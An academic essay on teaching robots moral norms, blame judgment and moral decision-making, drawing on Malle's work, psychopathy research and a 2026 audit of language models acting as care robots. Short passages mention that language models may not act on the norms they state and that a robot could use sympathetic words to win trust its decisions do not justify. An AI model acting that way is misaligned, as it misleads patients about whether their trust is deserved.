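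To activate the right norms, a robot must recognise the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and what its own role is. It could use these features to conclude that it is in a library, for example, and then activate the library's whole set of norms. Alternatively, each feature could activate its own norms, so that seeing a stranger's phone on a table would activate the norm against touching it, wherever the table was. In 2019 Malle, Bello and Scheutz thought machines could not yet recognise the relations that define many contexts, such as which person in which role is doing what. Models that take images as well as text can now often describe such relations, so this is less of an obstacle than it was.

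Norms also change, and people may keep demanding something after most of them have stopped doing it. A machine that stored one number for a norm's strength could not represent this, so Malle, Bello and Scheutz want separate estimates of how many people obey the norm and how strongly they insist on it. Some norms are incomplete until people apply them. Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, suggest that the parties to an interaction may have to negotiate what a norm requires. For example, "patients need their rest" does not settle whether a daughter who has travelled all day may stay past nine o'clock.

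This is why Malle expects robots to learn most of their norms among people. The 2019 paper recommends a hybrid approach in which designers build in a starting set of norms and the robot adds to and corrects it. Malle had earlier imagined a robot practising on novels, conversations and films while people corrected its inferences. Language models have since been trained on similar written material, although nobody selected it to teach the norms of a particular ward.

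### Words for norms, violations and responses

Moral vocabulary has three domains: norms, violations and responses to violations. Malle includes "intentional" and "knowingly" in the second domain, along with "wrong" and "thief", because it matters whether, for example, a nurse skipped a dose on purpose. A robot needs some words from each domain for its own use, but it also benefits from hearing them, because a patient's use of "reckless" or "unfair" is good evidence that the situation has moral significance.

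Malle, Bello and Scheutz found that English speakers largely agree on how to order words for norms by strength, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". A robot could use this order to estimate from a nurse's choice of words how strong a norm is on the ward.

In *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism*, Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014) studied 28 English verbs for responses to violations. They started with 40 synonyms of "blame" and its relatives in Roget's Thesaurus, then removed the rare, obsolete and ambiguous ones using dictionaries and a corpus of more than 425 million words. They placed each verb in the same sentence: "He [verbed] her for the bad thing she had done." Then they asked 300 people about ten properties of the act it described (Malle's 2015 summary gives the number as 12). These included how intense the critic's emotion was, how bad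 the offence had been, how socially acceptable the criticism was, whether it was more like a private thought or a public action, and how similar it was to blaming and to punishing.

Each participant answered only one of the ten questions, for all 28 verbs, so there were ten groups of 30. Because different groups rated emotion and severity, any correlation between the two had to come from people understanding the verbs in similar ways, rather than from each rater's own theory of how emotion and severity go together. Agreement within the groups was high, except on whether the criticism would lead the offender to improve, which is hard to guess without knowing the offender.

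Voiklis and colleagues then looked for a smaller number of dimensions underlying the ten properties. Three dimensions accounted for 78% of the variation, but the third consisted almost entirely of the question about improvement, so they mapped the verbs on the other two. One is intensity. Intense criticism responds to severe offences with strong emotion, resembles punishment, seems less acceptable and leaves less room for conversation. The other is interpersonal engagement, which separates criticism to the offender's face from criticism that the critic keeps private or shares with others. Together they give four groups of verbs:

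| | To the offender's face | In the offender's absence |
|---|---|---|
| Intense | lash out, attack, berate | vilify, revile, slander |
| Mild | point the finger, accuse, criticise, blame | disapprove, find fault, object to |

Malle proposes to give a robot the clearest verbs from each group as starter words, and to have it treat any other word as roughly equivalent to the nearest starter word. If a patient complained that the night nurse had "torn into" her, the robot could place the phrase near "lash out" and infer a strong emotion and a face-to-face encounter. For its own criticism, the robot would usually do better with the mild verbs, because telling a visitor "I object to your smoking here" gives the visitor a chance to answer.

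About half the verbs on the map ended up near the middle, in a leftover group that the two dimensions could not separate. Voiklis and colleagues suspect that the missing information concerns status, role and relationship. That seems right, since a head nurse can reprimand a junior nurse but a patient can only complain about one. The sentences also always had a man criticising a woman, and the map covers only English. A robot that runs on a language model already has all 28 verbs and hardly needs starter words, but its designers could use the map to check whether it picks a verb of the right intensity.

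### A method for teaching norms to a robot

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm N as a combination of five things:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D^f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D marks the action as prescribed or prohibited, and f is the force with which people demand this of one another. Together they give a number from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. P is the norm's prevalence, the extent to which the community actually obeys it. A norm for a hospital ward might look like this, with invented numbers:

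N = ⟨ward staff, in a patient's room, be quiet, +0.6, 0.9⟩

Staff on this ward demand fairly strongly that anyone in a patient's room be quiet, and about nine in ten people comply. A robot with only this norm would stay silent even when a patient asked what the tablets were for, so it needs further norms for variants of the context. Those in the table come from Malle and colleagues, except for the numbers.

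| Context | Action | Force |
|---|---|---|
| In a patient's room | Be quiet | +0.6 |
| In a patient's room, and the patient asks a question | Answer the question | +0.8 |
| In a patient's room, delivering medication | Announce yourself | +0.7 |
| Picking up pain medication | Ask for the chief physician's permission | +1.0 |

"Be quiet" and "answer the question" apply to different situations in the same room, so they don't contradict each other as they seem to. Such differences in context make up much of what the robot has to learn. The force of a norm matters when two norms still conflict after the robot has correctly identified the context, because it then has to weigh one against the other.

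The method also treats the robot's ordinary goals as norms. "Be efficient" could have a force of +0.3, which would make speed less important than politeness. In 2015 Malle asked whether goals could replace norms, but this method instead expresses goals as norms. The robot receives a penalty for breaking a norm but no reward for keeping one. Otherwise it could accumulate endless rewards just by not crashing into things.

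Teaching proceeds in four steps.

1. Researchers define the community and the robot's role, and find out which norms apply in the relevant contexts. They ask members of the community and, for a nursing robot, also consult training materials, hospital manuals and the people whom the robot will affect. The result is a "starting norm base".
2. Engineers put the starting norm base into a program that does not yet have a body, and the program uses it to plan its actions.
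3. People from the community play a "norm-learning game" with the program. A player might tell it that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants Ms Jones's medication taken to her room. The program proposes a sequence of actions and the player corrects it.
4. The engineers repeat the cycle with harder versions, in which the program has to recognise scenes from photographs and videos or move a simulated robot through a hospital in virtual reality. A physical robot goes to work only after it has proved reliable.

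Players in the game can correct three kinds of error by the robot. If it has mistaken the context, they name the right one and may point out what distinguishes it. If it has overlooked a norm, they add it. If it has the right norms but misjudges how strong one of them is, for example by entering a room before announcing itself, they tell it which action matters more. The robot can make these mistakes in the game without harming anyone. It can also compare feedback from different players, report inconsistencies and ask for clarification.

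Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of eight everyday scenes, including a library, a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant. Each person saw four of the scenes and had up to a minute per scene to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". On average, 77% of participants gave the most common prescription for a scene, but agreement fell quickly further down the list. The norms were highly specific to their contexts. Of the ten most common prescriptions for each scene, 80 in all, 87.5% appeared for only one scene, compared with 46% of the prohibitions.

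In a second experiment, 100 people judged whether norms applied to a scene. Half the norms were ones that earlier participants had listed for that scene, and half came from other scenes. People accepted more than 90% of the prescriptions that belonged to the scene and about half of those that did not. They judged prohibitions more slowly and accepted between 70% and 82% of them, with only a small difference between those that belonged to the scene and those that did not.

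One possible explanation was that "not allowed" contains a negation, which takes longer to process. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues repeated the listing task with "forbidden" and 120 people for each type of norm, and prohibitions still produced fewer answers, less agreement and less specificity than prescriptions. They think that a scene directly brings prescriptions to mind, whereas people usually think of a prohibition only when they consider doing what it forbids.

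If people do not list the prohibitions they take for granted, as this explanation holds, the method's first step will produce a starting norm base that omits some of the most serious moral norms. It may contain "announce yourself" but not "do not take a confused patient's money". The norm-learning game helps only if the robot happens to propose the forbidden act. Hospital manuals and professional codes will fill some of the gap, and for a care robot they are probably more important than the surveys.

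The results also concern people, not robots. They support the claim that norms depend on context, at least for American-style libraries and restaurants and for participants recruited online. They do not show that a machine can learn norms this way, and Malle and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a full test was "yet to come".

### Whose norms a machine should learn

The community, S in the formula, is harder to specify than it looks. A hospital contains nurses, doctors, managers, patients and relatives, and they demand different things of one another. Malle, Rosen and colleagues would take the robot's teachers from the community where it will work, but somebody has to decide who belongs to that community and how much each person's feedback counts. The format that Sarathy and colleagues designed expresses this decision as a numerical weight on each source, and a designer could quietly settle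 a dispute between patients and staff by setting those weights.

Some teachers will also be malicious. Malle, Bello and Scheutz mention Tay, a chatbot that users deliberately corrupted, but argue that children face bad teachers too and that communities must make up for them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a manufacturer can put copies of a badly taught robot in a thousand homes.

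A robot that runs on a language model has norms from its training, which may differ from local norms. Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested this in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, presented in June. They gave four language models the role of a robot that must choose which person or group to help first. The nine scenarios compared many with few, young with old, and high status with low status in care, education and public services. In one, a robot in a hotel evacuation must choose between three wheelchair users and one. In others, a companion robot must comfort either a child or a grandparent through a distressing night, and a rehabilitation robot must give a session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient.

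Ng and Kasneci gave each model every scenario in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, with four styles of prompt and 100 repetitions, for a total of 57,600 decisions. They compared the models' choices with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a fatal crash. People in all four countries preferred to spare larger groups, younger people and people of higher status, but to different degrees. On a scale from the weakest to the strongest preference among 117 countries, the preference for sparing more people scored 0.68 in the United States and 0.00 in Japan.

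The models' choices hardly followed these differences between countries. Ng and Kasneci measured whether a model favoured, say, the larger group more often in countries where people had favoured it more strongly. Their measure runs from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for a perfect match, and the overall score was 0.086. Mistral Large scored highest at 0.315, and DeepSeek R1 scored slightly below zero. In nearly half the tests that set many against few, a model gave the same response for all four countries. Models matched both the order of the countries and the direction of the preference in about 31% of the English and Spanish tests but only about 18% of the Chinese and Japanese ones. Part of the Western advantage was accidental, since a model that always helps the larger group will seem adapted to a country with a strong preference for larger groups.

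Telling the model which country it was in made no difference overall. Asking it to reason step by step made its choices less rigid but pushed the match below zero. The match rose to 0.319 when the prompt also described the country's tendency and mentioned that people sometimes decide the other way. Since those descriptions came from the same data as the benchmark, the gain mainly indicates that a model can follow local norms when the prompt states them. Even with this prompt, the model got worse at choices between many and few.

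The models tested, which also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, were well behind the best available when the study appeared, and newer ones may do better. They gave written answers to text scenarios, with only one scenario for each combination of setting and dilemma. A deeper problem is that the benchmark, the Moral Machine Experiment, recorded what people chose, and a widespread choice is not a norm unless people also demand it of each other. Japanese participants may have given less weight to the number of lives saved than Americans did without demanding that anyone else do the same. Ng and Kasneci present the data as a description of tendencies from 2016 and 2017, not as a moral target, and they warn that local tendencies may conflict with anti-discrimination law.

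A model that ignored national differences in how people choose between the chief executive and the homeless patient could therefore be doing the right thing. The models also differed from one another, and that result does not depend on the benchmark. In the American scenarios about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90%. GPT-4o mostly put the homeless patient ahead of the chief executive, but mostly rebooked a celebrity's ticket before an ordinary traveller's. Which patient gets help first could depend on which model the hospital bought, even though nobody there had chosen that norm.

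Ng and Kasneci leave organisations that deploy robots, and regulators, to decide when to impose universal constraints, adapt to local practice or require human oversight. The difference between moral norms and conventions offers a way to start. A robot should learn conventions from the people around it, such as how loudly to speak, whom to greet first and whether to use first names. But it should not learn a ward's habit of attending to rich patients first, however many people there follow it and expect it of others. Questions about age and numbers are harder, because reasonable people disagree about them and no convention settles them. For these, a hospital should at least choose its rule openly, involve patients in the choice and check that the robot follows it.

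### Adding roles to norms

Even within one community, a norm rarely applies to everyone. Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe a machine that learns by observing a classroom. Because nearly everybody sits and listens, it classifies the teacher, who stands and talks, as violating the norms. In the experiments with pictures, the researchers had to tell participants what role they had in each scene, because a waiter and a customer are supposed to do different things in the same restaurant.

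Ruchen Wen (2021), a roboticist, thinks such cases call for a different kind of moral theory. Most work on robots' moral competence has used norm-based reasoning, whose limitations are well known. Role-based theories start from the roles people have in relation to one another, such as nurse and patient. Philosophers of technology have discussed these theories at length, but roboticists have paid them little attention. Wen proposes a hybrid model in which a robot reasons with both roles and norms.

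A defender of norms could answer that the formula can already include roles. "In the classroom and a teacher" is a context, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz count the agent's own role among the features of a context. This handles the classroom case, but the robot still has only the norms that somebody has taught it for each role. An understanding of what a nurse is for could guide it in cases that no norm covers. If a patient asked for help writing a farewell letter to his children, a robot with a list of nursing norms might find none that applied, while one that understood the role as looking after the patient would have a reason to help.

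Roles are not enough either, because they carry bad expectations as well as good ones. Nurses, for example, can be expected to stay silent about a surgeon's mistakes. A robot would also need a norm that protects patients whatever its role demands, which is a good reason to prefer Wen's hybrid to roles alone. The robot's role is also less settled than a person's. A ward might regard it as a nurse, a nurse's assistant or a piece of equipment, and until the staff agree, the robot cannot determine whether it may reprimand visitors or should only report them.

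## Moral judgment, blame and emotion

Before a robot reprimands a visitor or reports one to the staff, it has to judge what the visitor did. Someone who unplugs a patient's drug pump may be a thief, a confused relative or a technician with the wrong room number. A robot that knows the ward's norms can recognise that nobody should unplug the pump, but it needs more than those norms to judge how far the person is at fault.

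### Judging an event and blaming an agent

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish event judgments, which evaluate an outcome or behaviour as bad, wrong or not permitted, from blame judgments, which evaluate an agent for their part in the event. People can make one without the other. In an earlier study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a participant objected morally to sex between men but said that she did not blame the men. When another researcher collected ordinary people's definitions of blame, fewer than 2% mentioned wrongness.

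Blame also differs from anger. People get angry at the weather, and patient people can blame somebody calmly. Above all, blame needs grounds. Malle and colleagues observe that a speaker may say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but that saying the same about why somebody deserves blame would be unacceptable. Because blame can damage the person blamed, people expect the critic to cite facts about that person, such as what they knew or could have done. A robot that gave a nurse a blame score of 0.8 but could not cite such facts would fail this standard, even if the score was right.

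### The path to blame

Malle and colleagues call their theory the Path Model of Blame. According to the model, someone who lacks information about a bad event will normally consider it in this order:

1. They detect an event that violates a norm.
2. They determine whether an agent, which may be a person or a group, caused it. If not, they may feel sad or angry, but they have nobody to blame.
3. They decide whether the agent brought the event about intentionally.
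4. If it was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. If it was unintentional, they consider whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity).

According to most theories, people blame others more for intentional harm than for accidents. In the Path Model, the judgment about intention also determines which information people consider next.

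Suppose a patient in a nurse's care receives twice the prescribed dose of morphine, and the patient's breathing becomes dangerously slow. This is bad whatever the explanation. But if a faulty pump delivered the extra dose, the nurse did not cause the harm, and any blame will go to whoever should have maintained the pump.

If she doubled the dose on purpose, her reasons decide how much blame she deserves. She deserves a great deal if she wanted the patient to stop complaining so that she could have a quiet night, but little or none if the patient was in agony and the doctor had just ordered the higher dose by telephone. Nobody needs to ask whether she could have avoided it, because she chose to do it.

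If the nurse meant to give the prescribed dose but picked up a double-strength ampoule, her reasons for giving morphine hardly matter. As a nurse, she had an obligation to check the strength. If the label was correct and legible, she could have done so, and she is to blame for not reading it. If the manufacturer mislabeled the ampoule, she could not have known, and the manufacturer is to blame instead. A visitor sitting by the bed might also have been able to read a correct label, but had no obligation to.

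Malle and colleagues expect people to consider obligation before capacity, because a person's role is often enough to establish an obligation, whereas capacity depends on their knowledge, skills and tools. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about obligation, as the characters in most experiments obviously had one. They also treat the order as only a default, since people who hear of a school shooting, for example, don't stop to ask whether it was intentional.

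### Tests of the order

Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, tested whether people look for information in the order the model predicts. In one experiment, participants read about norm violations and had to work out who or what was to blame. The researchers offered them different types of information in varying order, and participants accepted or rejected each offer. Those who knew only that something bad had happened were quickest and most likely to accept information about its cause. Once they knew that an agent had caused it, they most wanted to know whether the agent had acted intentionally. The pattern was the same when they had only two seconds to respond to each offer, so people can follow this order without long deliberation.

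In a companion experiment, participants could ask any question. When they learned that an act was intentional, they mostly asked about the reasons for it. After unintentional events they often asked about prevention, but also about the background and other people who might have been involved. The last step therefore fits unintentional events less well than intentional ones.

These experiments show what information people want, but not how they use it. Andrew Monroe and Malle tested this by giving participants new information after a first judgment. Participants read, for example, that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to be an accident, and judged how much blame he deserved. They then learned either that Eric could have prevented it or that he had a reason for doing it. A reason implies that the act was intentional, so participants who learned of one had to switch to the branch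 for intentional acts. They took longer to update their judgment than when they learned that he could have prevented it. This was true even when most of the scenarios required such a switch, which makes surprise an unlikely explanation.

A robot need not think in the same order as people do, but that order would help it decide what to ask. If it finds a patient with an overdose, it should establish who gave the drug before it asks anyone about motives. If it has classified the overdose as an accident and then hears that the nurse had complained about the patient all evening, it should reconsider whether she intended it, rather than just judge her more careless.

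### Whether people want to blame first and look for evidence later

In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) proposes that people react to a harmful event with spontaneous evaluations, which encourage them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. In one of Alicke's experiments, participants considered a driver who had an accident while speeding home to hide something. They judged him to be more of a cause of the accident when he wanted to hide cocaine than when he wanted to hide a present for his parents.

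Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have inferred that the man with the cocaine drove faster or paid less attention. The experiment did not measure such inferences, so it can't show which explanation is right. Other evidence suggests that any general wish to blame is modest. A meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) they cite found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame. In four studies of their own, people lowered their blame for mitigating facts as readily as they raised it for aggravating ones. On average, these people also ended up assigning the same level of blame as people who had received all the facts at once. Someone intent on blaming should have resisted the mitigating facts. But these studies used short stories about strangers, and people may be less fair to a colleague they dislike.

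Another criticism concerns the separation between the steps. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame may develop through a repeated, two-way process in which people think about causes and about how things could have gone differently. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* support this view. Participants rated people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of an outcome than people who did the same thing without that knowledge, because it was easier to imagine how the knowledgeable people could have prevented it. The Path Model puts cause in the second step and prevention in the fourth, so here a later step influenced an earlier one. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, conclude that the importance of intentions and beliefs depends on the kind of moral judgment and on the costs and benefits of the situation.

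The Path Model therefore works better as a list of the facts that bear on blame than as a fixed sequence of operations. Such a list is enough for many engineering purposes. Malle suggests that a computational model of blame would be a significant step forward if it matched people's sensitivity to these facts. But a model that matched people's ratings too closely would also treat the driver's cargo as evidence about the cause of the accident. A hospital that uses a robot to help investigate mistakes should want its judgments to differ from human ratings in such cases.

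### What a machine needs at each step

Malle names most of the abilities in the table below. The last column shows what might happen in the morphine case if a robot lacked that ability.

| Step | What the machine needs | What may go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a violation | Splitting what it sees and hears into separate events and comparing them with the norms for that setting | It records the overdose as an ordinary injection |
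| Finding the agent's part | Causal reasoning about how the events are connected | It blames the nurse for a faulty pump |
| Deciding on intention | Inferring what the nurse believed, wanted and meant to do | It takes her calm manner as a sign that she meant to double the dose |
| Weighing reasons | Inferring why she acted and checking her reasons against the norms | It reports her although the doctor had ordered the dose |
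| Obligation | Knowing who is responsible for what | It blames the visitor for not reading the label |
| Capacity | Counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would have happened if she had acted differently | It blames her for trusting a label that nobody could have known was wrong |

The first step is easier than the others. The same movement of a syringe can be good care at one dose and a violation at another, so a camera alone may not be enough. But a robot with access to the prescription only has to compare the dose with the one prescribed, without understanding anyone's mind. Even a robot that could do only this would be useful if it called a doctor at once and left people to judge fault.

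Intention is harder for a machine to learn from human answers, partly because those answers depend on how the question is asked. In a scenario by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the head of a company adopts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment, and does not care. When asked only whether he harmed the environment intentionally, about 80% of people say yes. Malle and colleagues report that when people could choose the most accurate description from several, 86% chose "knowingly" and only 1% chose "intentionally". A machine trained on the yes-or-no answers would learn to treat foreseen side effects as intended. It might then label a patient's nausea as intended by the nurse because she knew the drug would cause it.

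Counterfactual reasoning has the opposite problem, because with hindsight it can find a way that somebody could have prevented almost any accident. The nurse could have asked a colleague to check the ampoule, or called in sick. Malle and colleagues limit the capacity to prevent harm to alternatives that were reasonably available, and what counts as reasonable depends on the norms of the ward. If two nurses normally check every dose of morphine, asking a colleague was a reasonable alternative, but calling in sick was not. A robot therefore needs norms to judge capacity at the last step of the path, as well as at the first step.

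Shortcuts are also risky. People often fill in a step of a moral judgment with what they already believe about the agent, for example that a rival always does harm on purpose. A robot could similarly conclude from one earlier mistake in a nurse's record that she was careless again. The record is some evidence, but if the robot relies on it instead of investigating what happened, it will never discover that it was wrong about her.

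### The case for emotion

None of the abilities in the table is a feeling. Sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgment depends on emotion or partly consists of it, would therefore call the table incomplete. On their view, someone who has never felt anything at another person's suffering does not fully understand why causing it is wrong.

People who think emotion shapes moral judgment can cite a good deal of evidence. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) reviews several experiments in which researchers changed people's moral judgments by changing their mood. Disgust made people condemn acts more severely, and happiness made them more willing to accept using a person as a means to a greater good. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in emotion, are unusually willing to accept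 pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. When killing one person requires only flipping a switch, they judge much as other people do.

Haidt's social intuitionism, published in 2001, also gives emotion a large role, though a different one. Haidt holds that people usually make moral judgments through quick intuitions, and that reasoning is rarely the direct cause. If this is right, a robot that works through cause, intention and prevention is more like a person justifying a judgment than one making it.

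Malle and colleagues answer that Haidt's theory concerns judgments that something is bad or wrong, and that the studies behind it measured those judgments rather than blame. The stories in such studies also tend to make the agent's role, intention and lack of excuse obvious, leaving participants nothing to find out. This is a good answer about blame. People who had two seconds to respond still preferred the information that the Path Model predicts, so a quick judgment can still be informed. But the answer does not dispute Haidt's account of event judgments, and every blame judgment begins with one. If people needed emotion to see that an event was bad, they would need it for blame as well.

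In the 2015 paper, Malle argues that emotions can influence moral judgments, often accompany them and probably help people learn and enforce norms, but that there is little evidence that they are necessary. The experiments with disgust and happiness are consistent with this claim. They show that emotion can change a judgment, but so can alcohol, which people don't need in order to judge. The patients with brain damage are a more serious difficulty, since losing normal emotion altered some of their verdicts. Yet Malle and colleagues point out that such patients can still detect norm violations and tell moral ones from breaches of convention. Their injury seems to affect how they resolve certain conflicts between norms while leaving much of their moral judgment intact.

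### Moral judgment in psychopathy

Psychopathy is another test, because it combines a lack of empathy and guilt with traits such as dishonesty and poor impulse control. If moral judgment requires normal emotion, psychopathic people should be bad at it.

Children as young as three can distinguish violations of moral norms, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, which a teacher could permit. *Psychopaths and blame* describes an early study in which the psychologist James Blair gave this task to a small sample of psychopathic people. They tended to say that no authority could permit any of the acts, even talking in class. One explanation is that they do not empathise with victims, and so do not see what makes hitting different. But offenders might also condemn everything because they want to seem reformed. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) cite a later study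 that found no relationship between people's total psychopathy scores and their performance on the task.

Cima and colleagues compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and answered yes or no when asked if he would carry out the harmful act. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than by direct physical contact, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.81, against a conventional threshold of 0.05). In a separate stress test, only the psychopathic group showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol, which supports the assumption that their emotional responses were unusual.

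The study is too small to support the claim in its title. In four of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person by direct contact to help others, the psychopathic men said yes 20 to 40% more often than the other groups, but answers varied too much within the groups for the difference to be reliable. The researchers had IQ scores for only 20 of the 37 offenders. They also asked each man what he would do rather than what is right.

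Psychopathic traits seem to affect whether people say they would do a harmful act more than whether they judge it acceptable. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both questions. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice someone for a greater benefit, but no more likely to call it acceptable. A brain-scanning study, *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, likewise found no association between psychopathic traits and ratings of wrongness in 32 people. But most participants in both studies were far from having the full disorder.

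The largest body of evidence comes from *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy would account for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas in which one person dies to save others and 0.10 (not statistically significant) for tests of moral reasoning in Kohlberg's tradition.

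Even this small figure may be too high, since the average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. The results also varied greatly between studies. About 85% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance, so a single average describes the results poorly.

The tests themselves are a greater problem for conclusions about blame, because neither kind requires participants to judge how far somebody is at fault or to work out what an agent knew or intended. For the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a deficit, although a utilitarian would call it the correct answer. People may also give that answer either because they care about saving more lives or because they don't object to killing, and the answer alone doesn't show which. In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, Luke, Neumann and Gawronski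 (2021) tested 443 people with a method that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for doing nothing.

The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would accept. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's, which complicates the idea that they fully understand the norms but don't care about them.

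Overall, the research suggests that people with reduced empathy and guilt can still make moral judgments, but it does not rule out subtle deficits. Little of it examines blame.

### What follows for a machine without feelings

A designer may conclude from this that a lack of feeling does not by itself disqualify a machine from judging others. If a robot fails to notice an overdose or blames the wrong person, engineers should look first for a missing ability in the table, such as causal reasoning. Sentimentalists would need to name a moral judgment that the machine gets wrong despite having all the relevant facts and norms.

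They might find one, because psychopathic people are only a rough model of a machine. Psychopathic people have less of certain emotions but don't lack them entirely. They feel pain, and they grew up among people who got angry or upset when somebody broke a norm. They may have used those experiences to learn judgments that they can now make without much feeling. A machine can record that a patient cried or that a nurse sounded angry, and use this as evidence of a violation. Nobody has established that such records are a full substitute for having been hurt.

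Good judgment would not guarantee good conduct either, as with the child who notices a broken rule but cannot plan around it. Cima and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a similar gap between judgment and conduct in psychopathic people.

"Blame" also has a sense that would not apply to such a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes a typical case in which a person responds to being wronged with resentment and a rebuke. A machine without feelings cannot resent anything, but it could still judge how far the nurse was at fault, which is what a hospital needs when it investigates an overdose. The patient's family may want somebody to share their anger, and they will need a person for that.

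A machine has no anger to distort its reading of the evidence, but it could still be biased if it learned to assign blame from people whose anger distorted theirs. If its training included thousands of verdicts like the one on the driver with the cocaine, it could blame a nurse with a drug conviction more harshly for misreading a label than a colleague who made the same mistake.

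## Moral decision-making and action

A robot that can judge how far a nurse was at fault for an overdose still has to decide what to do when a patient begs for morphine. This is in one respect harder than assigning blame, because the outcome is not yet known. The robot can only estimate whether another dose would dangerously slow the patient's breathing.

### What makes people act morally

People behave well for many reasons, including mood, habit, imitation, group pressure, character and deliberate choice. Malle says communities welcome good behaviour from any of these sources but probably trust character and reasoned choice most, because these are most likely to produce the same behaviour when circumstances change. A nurse who records every ampoule only because her colleagues do may stop when she moves to a careless ward, and a robot that merely copied the staff around it would have the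 same weakness. Bad behaviour that comes from character or reasoned choice is also most likely to persist when circumstances change, so people feel most threatened by those who break norms for these reasons, and blame them most.

People's desires often conflict with norms, and two processes help them act well anyway. Empathy lets a person share somebody else's pain, which motivates them to relieve it, and self-regulation lets them hold back or redirect a selfish desire. As Malle argues, a robot without selfish desires would have no temptations to resist, so it would need much less of either process.

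A robot's ordinary goals can conflict with norms, as when a delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp to save time, but the robot may not need willpower to follow the norm. A person can conclude that she ought to stay with a patient and still go home. A planning program that scores every action and carries out the best one has no such gap between conclusion and action. Its designers can restrain it by giving the norm more weight than the goal. Language models can have this gap, since they do not always act on the norms they state.

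Empathy also earns trust, and Malle thinks unselfish goals cannot easily replace it for that purpose. People trust someone who responds with feeling to another person's suffering far more than someone who assesses it coldly, even if the cold assessment is correct. Malle suggests that a robot could build some of this trust by recognising pain and responding in sympathetic language, provided the words are not just a script or an attempt to coax trust out of the patient. Its actions would also have to show that it gives weight to the patient's needs.

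Suppose one robot refuses to give a patient morphine, says "I can see how much pain you're in" and leaves. Another refuses, calls a second doctor, helps the patient into a more comfortable position and comes back ten minutes later. Only the second robot has given the patient a reason to trust it. This difference matters more now that any language model can produce sympathetic sentences, because a robot could use them to gain trust even when its decisions do not justify that trust.

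### Whether a machine can choose

Some sceptics hold that moral choice requires free will that prior causes do not determine. Malle counts Selmer Bringsjord, a co-investigator on the Navy project, among them. If they are right, a program that computes its actions from its inputs never makes a moral choice.

Malle replies that most people mean something less demanding by free will. In studies by Malle and Andrew Monroe, people understood it as the ability to choose and to carry out one's intentions without much obstruction. By this definition, a robot that uses what it knows about the world to pursue its goals can choose. People also readily blame such a robot when it violates a norm. Malle thinks blame serves to give the offender reasons to act differently next time, so a robot must be able to take blame into account in later choices but does not need metaphysical free will.

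A survey of what people mean by free will cannot settle whether a machine could deserve blame. A designer who aims at partial moral competence can leave that question open, because a machine can use norms to choose an action whatever the answer. Malle's requirement that the robot learn from blame matters more in practice. A robot whose software never changed would make the same decision again after a patient reproached it. Language models have a similar limitation unless a developer retrains them or the system around them stores the complaint.

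A more technical objection is the frame problem, which in one version is the difficulty of choosing an action by computing all its relevant consequences. Another dose of morphine would affect the patient's breathing, the next dose, the ward's drug count and countless other things. The robot cannot calculate all these effects, so it needs some idea of which ones matter before it can safely ignore any.

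Malle answers that people don't compute all the consequences either. They rely on habits, scripts and predictions that worked in similar cases, learn from their mistakes, and deliberate more carefully when a case differs noticeably from the usual one. Robots could do the same. This is a good answer to the claim that a decision requires complete calculation, but it can be hard to notice that a case is different. Suppose another ward has put a painkilling patch on the patient's back, where the robot can't see it. The request looks ordinary, so a robot that follows its usual script will miss the patch that makes it dangerous. Nurses can miss such things too, which is a good reason for hospitals to use checklists, and a robot could follow the same ones. The frame problem therefore shows that robots will make mistakes, but it doesn't show that they can't make decisions.

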